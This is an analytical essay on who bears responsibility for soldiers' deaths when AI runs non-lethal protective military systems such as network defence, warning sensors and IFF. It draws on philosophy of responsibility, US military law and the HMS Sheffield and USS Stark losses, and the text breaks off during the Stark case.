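# Responsibility for soldiers' lives when an AI runs a defensive system that cannot kill

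## What these systems do, and what "responsibility" can mean

Armed forces use many systems that protect soldiers but have no weapons of their own. Satellites watch for missile launches, software looks for intruders on a headquarters network, and coded radio signals identify friendly aircraft to gunners. These can all be called protective systems, meaning military systems that guard forces by watching, warning, identifying or securing. Militaries have begun to give parts of this work to artificial intelligence, including the AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) that now defend US Army networks.

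When people die because a protective system failed, the direct killer is an enemy or sometimes a friendly gunner, and the dead are people who relied on the system. Whether an AI running the system bears responsibility for those lives depends on what the AI controlled and on what "responsibility" means, since an AI could be responsible in one sense but not in another.

### Four kinds of protective system

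Warning sensors are the easiest of these systems to picture. In January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at Ain al-Asad, a base in Iraq that housed American troops. According to the U.S. Army's *JTAGS initial entry course teaches missile detection*, Army crews monitoring infrared satellite data warned the troops. The sensors stopped none of the missiles, but the warning gave the troops time to get themselves to hardened shelters. Nobody died, though CBS News reported that 110 people needed treatment for traumatic brain injuries.

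In identification friend or foe (IFF), an interrogator on a ship, aircraft or missile battery sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back a coded reply. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, part of the Pentagon operational testing office's report for fiscal year 2014, describes an encrypted version with a "lethal interrogation", a final signal sent just before a weapon fires that can draw a reply even from a transponder on standby. IFF can confirm only friends, since an aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, a neutral or a friend with a broken transponder. Failures can also have mundane causes. In a 2013 exercise, the Navy's Aegis air-defence system could not come online on time because the published start-up procedure for its interrogator was wrong.

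Network defence software monitors computers. If a clerk's account logs in at three in the morning from an unfamiliar machine and starts copying convoy timetables, the software compares this with the account's usual behaviour and raises an alert. It may also isolate the machine, which means cutting it off from the network so that an intruder cannot reach other machines.

The fourth kind protects radio links and satellite navigation. An enemy can drown a signal in noise (jamming) or transmit a counterfeit one (spoofing). A truck's receiver might check the satellite position against data from the truck's motion sensors and warn the driver if they disagree, before a false position leads him down the wrong road.

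These systems differ from weapons that shoot down incoming missiles. The American C-RAM (counter rocket, artillery and mortar) includes both a warning system and a weapon. It "detects, warns and intercepts", according to the U.S. Army's *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*. Radars pick up the shell, an alarm gives soldiers a few seconds to take cover, and a rapid-firing gun tries to destroy the shell in the air. Northrop Grumman's *Short-Range Air Defense (SHORAD)*, a manufacturer's page, describes a product that connects C-RAM's warning capability to radars that Army brigades already have. Without the gun, C-RAM is a protective system that saves a life only if somebody hears the alarm and moves.

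Network defence and link protection are even further from firing a weapon, since they act on the force's own computers and radios and not on incoming shells. IFF is the closest, because its answer goes to someone who is about to fire, and a wrong answer can help kill the people the system exists to protect.

Two kinds of error matter throughout this report. A missed threat is a real attack or intrusion that the system fails to detect or treats as harmless. A false alarm is something harmless or friendly that the system treats as a threat. Designers can usually reduce one only by increasing the other, and the right balance varies. A false mortar alarm keeps soldiers face down for a few minutes, and if it happens every night, they stop being willing to get down at all. A false alarm in network defence can cut off a working radio during a fight.

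### How much the AI controls

An AI that guards the computer relaying those mortar warnings might find signs of an intruder on it. If the AI only advises, it alerts an analyst, who decides what to do and does it. Under human approval, the AI proposes isolating the computer and does so once a person authorises it. Under human supervision, it isolates the computer at once, while a person watches and can reverse the step. The AI may also act alone, with nobody in a position to stop it in time.

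In *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, C. Anthony Pfaff (2020), a professor at the US Army War College, sets out a similar hierarchy for AI systems involved in life-and-death decisions. He argues that commanders and operators should either authorise every potentially harmful action or monitor the machine and be able to prevent such actions. Where neither is possible, forces should use the machine only if they can trust it to do at least as well as human soldiers. He concedes that keeping a human in the loop takes time, and a fast missile leaves very little.

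This ladder fits weapons better than protective systems. A person can catch a false alarm by refusing a proposal to isolate a computer, but a missed threat often produces no proposal to refuse. Human approval therefore gives much weaker protection against missed threats, which let an enemy through, than against false alarms.

Even when a proposal appears, the person may approve it out of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An analyst who has already approved two hundred sound proposals that day is in a poor position to spot a bad one.

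Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) chiefly argue in *Stop Saying "AI"*, a February 2026 survey of military systems, that how serious any of this is depends on the job the AI does. They point out that a face-recognition tool raises worries about bias over how people look, while a tool that transcribes intercepted radio traffic raises worries about dialect, so criticism of one may not apply to the other. They want debates to name the particular system and its use. They also observe that two systems can make the same mistake at the same rate, but the mistake can be more serious in one solely because of what its outputs are used for. An example would be the same intrusion detector on a pay office's network and on a missile-warning network.

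Wood and colleagues' survey has no section on network defence, warning or IFF. The closest topic it covers is mission support, such as automated aerial refuelling, where they find few ethical problems and mostly a technical question of whether the system can do what people require of it. For a protective system, that question is hard to separate from the moral one, because soldiers' lives depend on the answer.

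### One word, several questions

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart uses the story of a drunken sea captain to show how many things "responsible" can mean. The captain is responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew because that is his role. He gets drunk every night and is responsible for the loss of the ship because he caused it. Doctors judge him responsible for his actions, meaning that he is sane. The courts find him criminally and civilly responsible, and he is morally responsible for the deaths. The captain blames the winter storms. Storms can be responsible in the causal sense, as Karin Boxer notes in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, but they can't be held legally responsible.

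The same senses of responsibility can be applied to a military case. Pfaff describes how some American units in Iraq used software to choose the safest convoy routes from records of attacks and other incidents. On one occasion it recommended a road where attackers then killed US soldiers. The road had earlier ranked among the most dangerous in the area, so convoys had stopped using it. As a result, the records showed no new attacks there, and the software came to rate the road as safe. The program had no weapon and existed to keep soldiers away from danger, and its error was a missed threat. Pfaff's brief account does not say who checked the recommendation, so any judgement of the people involved has to stay conditional.

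The first kind of responsibility the software might bear for those deaths is causal, which means having made a difference to whether the harm happened. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) count something as a cause, though not necessarily the main one, if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. Attackers on the road, a convoy leaving base and a recommendation that sent it that way make up such a set. Without the recommendation, the other conditions would not have been enough, unless the commander would have chosen the road anyway. So the software was probably a cause, as were the attackers.

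The same test applies when an AI fails to produce an output, an omission that Porter and colleagues count among the things that can lead to an accident. On their test, a mortar alarm that never sounds is a cause of a death only if a working alarm would have left time to take cover. An AI can therefore be causally responsible for soldiers' deaths. Bad weather can be too, so this answer alone is not very useful.

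Role responsibility means having been given the task of preventing a harm. Hart used "role" loosely enough that two friends on a mountaineering trip each have a responsibility if they agree that one looks after the food and the other the maps. Boxer reports Hart's guess that the word "responsibility" suits fairly complex duties that need "care or attention over a protracted period", but not an order to pick up one piece of litter. Watching a network for months takes that kind of attention, but whether a machine can supply care is much more doubtful. Porter and colleagues deal with this by splitting roles into tasks, moral duties and legal duties, and on their account an AI can hold only tasks. The route software therefore had the task of finding the safest road, while people kept the duty to the soldiers in the trucks.

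Those people were also responsible for giving the software a task it could perform. Porter and colleagues say an assigned role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the capabilities and support available, and free of conflict with other duties. An example with invented numbers shows how the route software failed. Suppose a road has ten attacks in a hundred trips, and convoys then stop using it. The next month's records show no attacks and no trips. A ranking by number of attacks puts this road among the safest, although its attack rate (attacks divided by trips) is now zero divided by zero, which is no use to a planner. A program that looks only at attacks cannot do the job. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for safety-critical AI, draws on earlier research to list ways in which roles fail: nobody has the task, two parties have it, or nobody communicates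 it. Perhaps nobody had the task of checking whether the roads without attacks were simply unused.

To be morally responsible for something is to deserve blame or praise for it. Porter and colleagues hold that an actor is responsible for a result only if they helped cause it, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen it. Blame also requires that the actor fell short of a moral duty or a decent standard of care. They rule AI systems out because such systems "cannot choose not to act as they do". Other philosophers argue that machines can't be responsible because they lack consciousness or understanding, and Pfaff borrows the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that humans, unlike machines, "give a damn".

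Porter and colleagues follow the dominant view in assuming the exclusion, and do not try to prove it. One could reply that philosophers have also argued for centuries about whether people can choose otherwise. That reply does little to show that the route software was responsible, since it had no grasp that anyone might die, but it could matter for more capable systems. Hart's doctors asked whether the captain had the capacity to understand and control what he did. Porter and colleagues leave that sense of responsibility out of their scheme because they take the capacity for granted in people, but the moral question about an AI largely depends on whether it has that capacity, which nobody can assume.

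The software only advised, so the commander could presumably have refused to use the road. Whether he could have foreseen the attack depends on what he and his staff knew, and somebody had once classed that road as dangerous. If the software had dispatched the trucks by itself, the choice that mattered would have been someone's earlier decision to let it.

Legal responsibility has its own rules. Criminal liability generally requires a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that results from the breach and falls within the duty's scope. According to Porter and colleagues, no legal system treats an AI as a legal person, so the route software could not be sued, prosecuted or convicted. Even among humans, legal liability doesn't always imply blame, since an employer may have to pay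 for an employee's negligence without having done anything wrong.

Accountability means having to explain a decision and face consequences for it. (Porter and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean deserving blame.) A commander can owe an explanation for a lost convoy even if the explanation clears him. Software can keep a log that helps investigators, but it has no rank or career to lose. Pfaff thinks a lack of accountability does damage beyond the single case. He compares it with an office where nobody has to answer for coming in late, and fairly soon the rule about coming in on time no longer exists.

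A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and no person seems fairly to blame. Pfaff argues that this can happen even when the developer, the manufacturer and the operator have all done their jobs, because a learning system can err while working as designed. The convoy case does not look much like this, because the error was simple and anybody who remembered why the road was empty could have caught it. Blame is harder to assign when a neural network classifies an intruder's traffic as harmless and even its designers cannot reconstruct why.

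## The argument that protecting networks and sensors is a matter of life and death

Writers on military AI usually reserve the phrase "life-and-death decision" for weapons. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, opens with the question of what happens when AI gets the power to make such decisions, then moves directly to weapons that select and attack targets without human help. By that usage, the route software in Iraq made no life-and-death decision, although soldiers died on the road it recommended.

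The case for a wider usage takes five steps:

1. Soldiers act on information from their networks and sensors.
2. An enemy who blinds, reads or falsifies those networks and sensors can get the soldiers killed.
3. So whoever controls the protection of the networks and sensors controls part of the soldiers' risk of death.
4. Anyone who controls part of other people's risk of death, and has accepted that control as a task, has life-and-death responsibility for them.
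5. So whoever has accepted the task of protecting the networks and sensors has life-and-death responsibility for the soldiers.

This is role responsibility, and it matters that the guard accepted the task. If a hobbyist in another country notices a break-in on an army's network, he briefly controls part of the soldiers' risk. He probably ought to report it, but he hasn't agreed to guard them and nobody is relying on him.

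An AI can't accept a task the way a corporal can. Protecting networks and sensors is just as serious when an AI does it, and on Porter and colleagues' account, some person still holds the duty that goes with the job. The argument doesn't show that the AI deserves blame when the job goes badly.

The argument also needs the protection to make a difference. If the enemy gets in whatever the guard does, the guard controls nothing.

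### How far soldiers depend on data

Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* describes a mock battle that American soldiers fought with blanks in the Mojave Desert in 2026. Their platform combined more than 40 applications into one picture of the battlefield, and their tablets showed friendly forces, vehicles and buildings in real time. A soldier who holds his fire because of what the tablet shows is relying on every system that supplied that information. Axios judges that in future wars, data delays, cyberattacks and wrong AI outputs could all be deadly, though the exercise itself did not involve live combat.

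Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform because of connection problems, and others kept whiteboard maps as backups while they learned to use the tablets. A whiteboard backup makes a unit less vulnerable to an enemy who disables its network. It may also help the unit catch a false position, if someone compares the whiteboard with the tablet. But it doesn't help against an enemy who secretly reads the unit's location, because nothing looks wrong on either map.

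The ethicist Shannon French, in *War and Technology*, argues more broadly that data systems without weapons can have "life-or-death consequences". She thinks autonomous weapons have already had plenty of attention, so she starts with software that routes troops, helps medics choose whom to treat first, identifies threats or clears an area as safe. Even a routing system, which looks like the least troubling of these, depends on good data, and French points out that an enemy can hack any automated system. Digital systems also gather information in one place, which helps commanders but means an enemy gains more by breaking in.

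It would help if soldiers treated the output with suspicion, but French gives reasons to doubt that they will. In one study she cites, airline pilots worked with a flight-planning tool that sometimes gave bad recommendations. When the situation was uncertain, 40% of them reasoned less or not at all and went along with the tool, even though they had the means to check it. In another experiment, researchers deliberately built a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. Many of the graduate students who saw its results trusted it until the researchers explained that it relied on the snow. An enemy who learns that a military classifier relies on a similarly irrelevant feature can add that feature to a scene to fool it.

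French is writing about the systems an enemy might break into, not the software that keeps him out, but the argument extends easily to that software. If a false route can kill the people in a convoy, then keeping the enemy out of the route data protects them. The protection matters less often than the route, because it saves someone only when an enemy tries to get in, would otherwise succeed and would then use what he found.

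### The case for treating protection as a lesser matter

An opinion article published in May 2026 by The Cipher Brief, a national-security outlet, gives the best reasons for treating network defence differently from weapons. It accepts that the stakes in cyber operations aren't zero, but argues that they don't put lives directly at risk on the scale that strikes do. Failed network defence leaves "a compromised network rather than a destroyed building". The article also argues that rules should distinguish irreversible actions, such as dropping a bomb, from reversible ones, such as isolating a computer, which an analyst can reconnect if the AI was wrong.

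This position is stronger because attackers now exploit software flaws so soon after they are disclosed. The author cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. That time fell to about a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and below a week and then below a day in 2026. The tracker projects one minute by 2028. If a person must review every fix before it is installed, attackers may already be inside by the time the review is finished. The review may also accomplish little. The author recalls a Microsoft programme in which engineers in China maintained US government systems while "digital escorts" in America formally entered their changes, often without understanding them. When reviewers approve changes they don't understand, the author thinks responsibility lies more heavily with the developers,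 testers, commanders and policymakers who decided what the system could do.

Much of this seems right, and the advice about speed can even follow from the five-step argument. If soldiers' lives depend on shutting an intruder out quickly, then a slow approval step leads to deaths too, so anyone who thinks network defence is a life-and-death job may have more reason to let software act at once. The comparison between a network and a building is the weak point, because it considers only the first effect of a failure. Reversing an action doesn't always reverse its consequences. If the enemy read the convoy's timetable on Monday night, restoring the network on Tuesday does nothing for the people in the trucks.

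The claim about scale could still be true of most networks. Most military computers hold nothing that would help anybody aim a missile, and an AI guarding the canteen's payment system probably isn't responsible for many lives.

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, come to a similar view from the perspective of military command. Both work at the National Defense University in Washington but write in a personal capacity. They suggest that AI systems which gather intelligence or classify sensor data "could be afforded more latitude", while choosing and attacking targets would require immediate human approval, because only people can judge whether an attack is proportionate or weigh the harm it may do to bystanders. Sorting radar returns doesn't seem to call for that kind of judgement, and officers' attention is scarce. They still want monitoring,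 a means of intervening and a permanent record for every AI function, including those that handle sensor data, with people answerable from the first configuration to the final review.

The officer who approves targets sees only what the classifier passes on, so he never gets to decide about an enemy drone that the software classes as friendly. If the software makes the opposite mistake with a friendly helicopter, he does get to decide, but the helicopter is already labelled "hostile" when he sees it. French objects to such labels even when they come with a percentage. She would prefer a system that reports where some men are and what they are doing, and lets soldiers judge whether the men are a threat. Giving the classifier latitude therefore gives it some control over decisions that were supposed to stay with people.

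Public opinion gives the opposing side some support. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. In every country, average support was higher for the three non-lethal uses than for the three lethal ones. But one of the non-lethal uses was an AI that recommends safe evacuation routes during combat, where a wrong recommendation could kill everybody who follows it. The researchers sorted the uses by whether the AI takes a direct part in lethal force, so the result shows how people feel about machines that kill, not that they think little is at stake in an evacuation. Some of them may have supported that use because it could save lives.

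### The enemy does the killing

An obvious objection is that the enemy, not the guard, kills the soldiers, and does so on purpose. English and American law has a similar doctrine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes. Somebody who carelessly starts a chain of events may escape liability if another person's later act "breaks" the chain. The later act must be voluntary, done for reasons the first person didn't supply, and highly culpable, which usually means that the harm was intended. An enemy gunner who finds a platoon's position on a hacked network and shells it seems to fit, because he acts after the guard, intends the harm, and has reasons that nobody on the defending side gave him.

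The doctrine doesn't fit the gunner perfectly. It doesn't cover people who act under the pressure of a legal duty, and he is probably under orders. If he shelled a lawful target, he may not be culpable at all. Judges developed these rules for crimes and accidents, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on them to argue either side.

A better reply is that a guard's job is to protect against people who choose to attack. A night watchman who sleeps through a burglary isn't excused because the burglar chose to come. The law has a similar principle. People usually aren't liable for failing to prevent a harm, but there are exceptions for those who have a special status, have undertaken to help or created the danger themselves. A guard has undertaken to help, which is much the same reason armies punish sentries who sleep at their posts.

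The gunner's responsibility also does not reduce anyone else's. He can be wholly responsible for firing while the people in charge of the network are wholly responsible for leaving it open. The objection does show that the guard is not the killer, and it would be wrong to call a failed intrusion detector one. But the five-step argument is about who had the job of keeping soldiers alive, and someone can fail at that job without killing anybody.

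### Failing to protect is not killing

A related objection is that letting people die is less serious than killing them. Able philosophers have defended this view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reviews their main arguments.

Philippa Foot thinks of harm as the end of a sequence of events. A person does harm by starting the sequence or by keeping it going when it would have stopped. A person merely allows harm by removing a barrier that would have stopped the sequence, or by failing to step in. On this account an AI that misses an intrusion allows harm, since the enemy started the sequence and the AI failed to stop it. Foot connects this difference to the one between negative rights, which are rights against interference, and positive rights, which are rights to help. Negative rights are generally stronger, so it takes less to justify withholding help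 than to justify an attack. If that is right, the soldiers have a weaker claim against a guard who misses the enemy than against someone who shells them.

Warren Quinn agrees that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, but he separates this from how bad it is to harm someone without a justification. In his example, the police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter someone's home, yet when they break in for no good reason, their act is at least as bad as the citizen's. Quinn thinks blame depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how easily other considerations can override the right that was violated. The same reasoning applies to a commander guarding a network. He might justifiably leave it thinly defended because he needs his analysts elsewhere, and he would need a far better reason to shell his own troops. But if he left it open out of laziness,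 he has no justification, and the fact that a weaker one would have been enough does little to excuse him.

Fiona Woollard argues that people are sometimes permitted to let harm happen because our bodies and belongings wouldn't really be ours if anyone in need could make unlimited demands on them. Morality therefore has to protect us from harm by others and also leave us free, within limits, not to help. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of her book, objects that her analysis can't account for some clear cases of doing harm. That objection concerns where she draws the line between doing and allowing, so her explanation of the permission could still be right. The explanation works well for a passer-by, who is free to pursue other plans, but badly for a soldier on watch, who has given up that freedom until his shift ends. It works even worse for software, which presumably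 has no life of its own to pursue. Frances Kamm similarly suggests that if some reasons for distinguishing doing from allowing harm rest on the agent's personal point of view, they may not apply to a machine that has no experiences.

This doesn't settle what the people who design and use the machine owe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard thinks that how the distinction applies to designers and users of machines depends partly on norms that society hasn't established yet. Armed forces could establish some of these norms by writing down who undertakes to protect whom.

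The soldiers' reliance on the guard makes the guard's position worse again. Kamm says that someone whom we let die loses only the life he would have had through our help. That's true of a stranger drowning in a lake, but soldiers who rely on a guard can lose more. Suppose a platoon reports its position every hour because it believes its radios are secure. If it had known that nobody was guarding them, it would have kept silent. When the protection fails, the platoon can end up worse off than if it had never had any.

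The objection is weaker for false alarms than for the missed threats discussed so far, because the AI acts on a false alarm. For example, it might mistake a software update for an attack and isolate a healthy radar ten minutes before a rocket arrives. Philosophers discuss a similar case, in which a firefighter sets up a net under a man who has jumped from a burning building and someone else takes the net away. Quinn would call taking it away doing harm, while Foot's scheme counts it as allowing harm because it removes a barrier. Others give it a category of its own.

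Jeff McMahan's test counts removing a barrier as allowing harm, rather than doing it, only if the person who removes it also provided it, and the barrier either needs more from him to keep working or isn't yet in operation. The AI didn't provide the radar, and the radar was already working, so the isolation would count as doing harm. But McMahan designed the test for people, and an AI that belongs to the same army as the radar might count as part of the same team. Courts face the same question when a defendant stops a lifeguard from saving a swimmer. They often, but not always, treat him as a cause of the drowning.

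### The chain is long and uncertain

The last objection is that too much has to go wrong between a missed intrusion and a death. The enemy has to get in, find something useful, pass it to people with weapons and hit somebody. Legal causation can also "peter out" with distance, and people usually aren't liable for harms caused by a freak coincidence.

But a long causal chain is only a problem if its steps are unlikely to follow from one another. The law has a maxim that no intended harm is too remote, so an insider who switches off a detector to help the enemy find his unit can't use the steps in between as a defence. Where nobody intended the harm, responsibility seems to depend on how likely each step was and whether the people in charge could have foreseen it.

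An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a system misses one intrusion in ten. When it misses one, there is a 0.5 chance that the enemy reads the positions of troops. When he reads them, there is a 0.4 chance that he strikes, and a strike kills five soldiers on average. The expected number of deaths per attempted intrusion is then:

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 = 0.1

Over 200 intrusions, that makes 20 expected deaths. If engineers halve the missed rate to 0.05, they save ten lives on average. No single intrusion looked very dangerous, since 98 in every 100 led to no strike, but the risk added up over many attempts.

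The multiplication works only because each probability is conditional on the step before. The 0.4 is the chance of a strike once the enemy has read the positions. Multiplying by the full 0.4 is correct only if the enemy wouldn't have struck otherwise. If they had a 0.1 chance of finding and hitting the same troops with a drone anyway, then reading the positions adds only 0.3 to the risk, and halving the missed rate saves 7.5 lives instead of ten.

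The sum also assumes that every detected intrusion is harmless and that the improvement has no harmful side effects. Suppose engineers halve the missed rate by making the detector more sensitive, and it wrongly isolates 500 more radios and sensors over the same period. If each of those mistakes has a 1% chance of leading to an attack that kills two people who would otherwise have had warning, the extra false alarms cause ten deaths on average, and the improvement saves no lives overall.

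The result depends on the inputs, which are made up. If the chance that a missed intrusion exposes troop positions were 0.001 instead of 0.5, the 200 intrusions would lead to 0.04 expected deaths, and The Cipher Brief's author would be right about that network. Real figures would have to come from actual wars, and the hacked phones and apps in Ukraine are an obvious place to look. The uncertainty of the chain is a reason to find out which networks carry this kind of risk rather than assume that none do.

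Even a well-founded estimate of expected deaths wouldn't be enough to determine who deserves blame, because blame depends on people's motives and the alternatives they had. A ten per cent failure rate might be the best any detector can achieve, in which case the people who bought it did nothing wrong. The same rate, and so the same expected deaths, might also result from a contractor skipping the testing or somebody sabotaging the system.

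Luck also affects how many soldiers die. If the intrusions are independent of each other, the system with the 10% miss rate has about a 2% chance of getting through all 200 without a strike. The better system has about a 13% chance, so it will probably lose some soldiers too. Anyone who judges two commanders only by how many of their soldiers died will therefore sometimes blame the one who chose the better system.

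An average can also hide who bears the risk. French argues that the kind of error matters as well as the number. In her view, it would be wrong to use a triage program that made fewer mistakes than human medics but consistently underestimated the survival chances of one race or gender. A network guard could be unfair in a similar way. Suppose 160 of the 200 intrusions target a headquarters with new equipment, where the system catches every one, and the other 40 target a reserve unit with old radios, where it misses 20. The system still misses only 10% overall, but the reservists bear all the risk. If their commanders knew this and told them that the network was 90% secure, the reservists would have a complaint that the expected number of deaths doesn't reflect.

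## Human watchkeepers: sentries, HMS Sheffield, USS Stark and Tower 22

A sentry is the closest human counterpart to an AI that runs a protective system, because he can protect a sleeping camp just by shouting if he sees the enemy in time. He faces severe punishment under military law if he fails. Investigators have reconstructed, sometimes minute by minute, what people in his position saw and did before a disaster.

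### The sleeping sentry

Article 95 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for American service members, applies to any sentinel or lookout who is drunk or asleep on post, or who leaves before being properly relieved. The statute allows a court-martial to impose a death sentence if the offense occurs in time of war, and any punishment except death at other times.

*UCMJ Article 95*, a guide by the law firm My Military Lawyers, lists only two main elements for prosecutors to prove: the accused held a post as a sentinel or lookout, and he was drunk, asleep or gone. They must prove a further element if he did it in time of war or while receiving special pay. Loitering on post, or sitting down when he shouldn't, is also an offence. The evidence can be very ordinary, as in an older appeal in the legal database Counsel Stack, from when the offence was article 113, where the judges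 discuss a witness who had no doubt that the accused was asleep.

A sentry who sleeps through a quiet night commits the same offence as one who sleeps through a deadly attack, though a court may well sentence them differently. The article also doesn't mention a weapon. American law therefore treats guarding people as a grave matter in its own right, which supports the step in the five-step argument that ties life-and-death responsibility to the task.

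But article 95 only covers a few ways of failing. A sentry who stays awake, looks straight at the enemy and takes him for a returning patrol hasn't broken it. Software doesn't drink or doze, so nearly all of its failures would be of this wide-awake kind. (A program that crashes might count as leaving its post.)

Dereliction of duty, an offence under article 92, is much broader. The accused must have had a duty, known about it or had good reason to know, and failed to perform it, whether on purpose, through neglect or through "culpable inefficiency". Dereliction doesn't carry the death penalty, even in wartime. Here too nobody needs to have died, although a death can raise the maximum sentence. Someone who honestly does his best and gets it wrong isn't derelict, so a court has to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done with the same screen and the same few minutes.

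The loss of HMS Sheffield, the attack on USS Stark and the drone strike on Tower 22 all raise that harder question. In each case people were awake and on watch when the attack came.

### HMS Sheffield

In the Falklands War of 1982, the British destroyer HMS Sheffield served as a kind of sentry. Ash's *HMS Sheffield Tragedy* says her role was to protect the two aircraft carriers at the centre of the British force and act as a decoy for them. On 4 May she was one of three destroyers in a screen some 18 miles west of the main body. Two Argentine jets fired two Exocets, anti-ship missiles that skim the sea, and one hit her. UK Defence Journal reports 20 dead and 26 injured. The ship sank six days later.

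The government explained what went wrong in a written answer to Parliament (Hansard, 1986). Sheffield's receiver for detecting enemy radar missed the signals because the ship's own satellite transmitter was interfering with it. The ship's radar did not initially show the attack either, because the jets flew in very low. Another destroyer, HMS Glasgow, detected signs of the attack "only a very few minutes" before the missile struck. By the time Sheffield's crew understood the threat, it was too late to respond.

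Glasgow's contacts might have helped more if people had trusted them. There had been false radar contacts on previous days, and the British had never faced an air-launched Exocet before, so there was some doubt about whether the new contacts were real. The earlier false alarms had made a missed threat more likely, as they do with a mortar alarm.

It would be hard to blame whoever was listening to the receiver for hearing nothing. The decision that mattered was to transmit an urgent tactical signal to a ship in the same task group that was too far away for ordinary radio. According to the minister's answer in Hansard, the people responsible had not thought the danger serious enough to rule out sending it. That judgement turned out badly, but they had to weigh one danger against another, since a fleet that can't coordinate is also at risk. An AI that managed a ship's radios would face the same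 choice, perhaps many times a day, and its designers would have to decide in advance when a message is important enough to justify blocked reception.

The naval board of inquiry was more critical than the minister. According to UK Defence Journal, it believed the outcome might have been different "if all the right reactions had been taken quickly". A Sea Harrier squadron commander who had helped defend the ship later claimed the Navy could have avoided the loss, according to The Independent's *Admiralty 'ignorance led to loss of Falklands warship'*. Even so, nobody faced a court martial.

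The public also waited a long time for an explanation. MercoPress' *Findings into the loss of HMS Sheffield become public* (2006) reports that the government released a censored version of the findings 24 years after the attack, in response to freedom-of-information requests. Ministers withheld all the witness statements and anything that might harm the forces' capability or security. The fleet commander's copy of the Ministry of Defence's *Board of Inquiry* report stayed classified until September 2017. Accountability requires an explanation, and the Navy had given one only to itself. An army that loses soldiers because of a flaw in its network-defence AI would have an even better excuse for secrecy, because publishing the flaw could help the next intruder.

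### USS Stark

USS Stark, an American frigate, was patrolling international waters in the Persian Gulf on 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, when an Iraqi Mirage jet fired two Exocet missiles at her. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp conducted the Navy's formal investigation, taking testimony from the crew and reconstructing the evening's events from radio recordings. The U.S. Naval Institute considers his investigation more authoritative than a parallel congressional inquiry, which interviewed only enlisted sailors.

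This was a different sort of failure from Sheffield's, because the crew knew about the aircraft for about an hour. A radar plane was tracking it, and another ship kept reading out its position. In the version that the U.S. Navy (2018) released, with many passages blacked out, the last minutes went roughly like this:

| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20:50 | The technician who operates the ship's last-ditch anti-missile gun leaves for the toilet without telling the officers in charge of the watch |
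| 20:57 | The captain leaves the bridge for his cabin |
| 21:01 | A radar operator picks up the jet on Stark's own radar and tracks it from then on |
| 21:03 | He asks a lieutenant for permission to radio a standard warning, and the answer is "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | The jet turns towards the ship from about 32 nautical miles away, and nobody in the operations room notices |
| 21:07 | The jet fires its first missile, and a lookout reports a bright light, which the watch first takes for a surface contact |
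| 21:08 | The ship radios two warnings to the jet, and the jet fires again |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart |

The crew had about eight minutes to respond from their own first radar contact, four from the turn and two from the first launch. The officer running the watch noticed the turn at about 21:07 and then tried to do several things at once. An ensign telephoned the captain's cabin, got no answer, and then needed the weapons console, but the ship's second-in-command was sitting at it. That officer had come in a few minutes earlier on routine business and hadn't asked what was going on. The lookout's shout of "missile inbound" reached the bridge but not the officer who could have ordered a response. The ship did not fire a weapon or use a countermeasure.

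The main cause seems to have been the watch officers' assumption that the jet would fly harmlessly past, as others had. The team organised itself to collect data for the report it would have to file afterwards. But briefers had warned them that an indiscriminate attack on an American ship was a real danger, though a deliberate one was unlikely, and the rules of engagement stated that US forces did not intend "to absorb a first attack". The captain also believed that the ship was at a higher state of alert than his watch officers did.

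Software could have checked every second, without being told to, whether the jet was staying on the same bearing while its range fell, which would mean it was heading straight for the ship. But the alert would have gone to officers who had already decided that the jet was harmless. If an AI had proposed the standard warning at 21:03 and waited for approval, it might have been given the same answer as the radar operator.

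A program could also have relied on the assumption. Iraqi jets had flown similar attack runs over the Gulf on 13 and 14 May and twice on the morning of the 17th, and none had harmed Stark. A model trained on such records could easily have classed these flights as no danger to American ships, much as the convoy software in Iraq classed an unused road as safe.

Sharp recommended courts-martial for the captain, Glenn Brindel, and the officer running the watch, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark Capt. Reprimanded, Won’t Be Court-Martialed*, both faced charges of dereliction of duty over the ship's readiness, but an admiral dealt with them at a non-judicial hearing and issued letters of reprimand. Both left the Navy. The second-in-command received a letter of admonition, a lesser punishment. The Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar* reports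 that the Navy set aside the courts-martial after the two men accepted responsibility, but that Brindel later argued that the radars and electronics "did not function as advertised".

The ship's automatic system for detecting and tracking aircraft was out of action, and the anti-missile gun had a wiring fault that the captain knew about but hadn't formally reported. But faulty radar can't explain why nobody noticed the turn, because the crew was tracking the jet continuously at the time. Brindel's defence may be stronger for the missiles themselves, since the Navy censored much of what its investigators found about the ship's electronics. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes Sharp's conclusion that the combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed".

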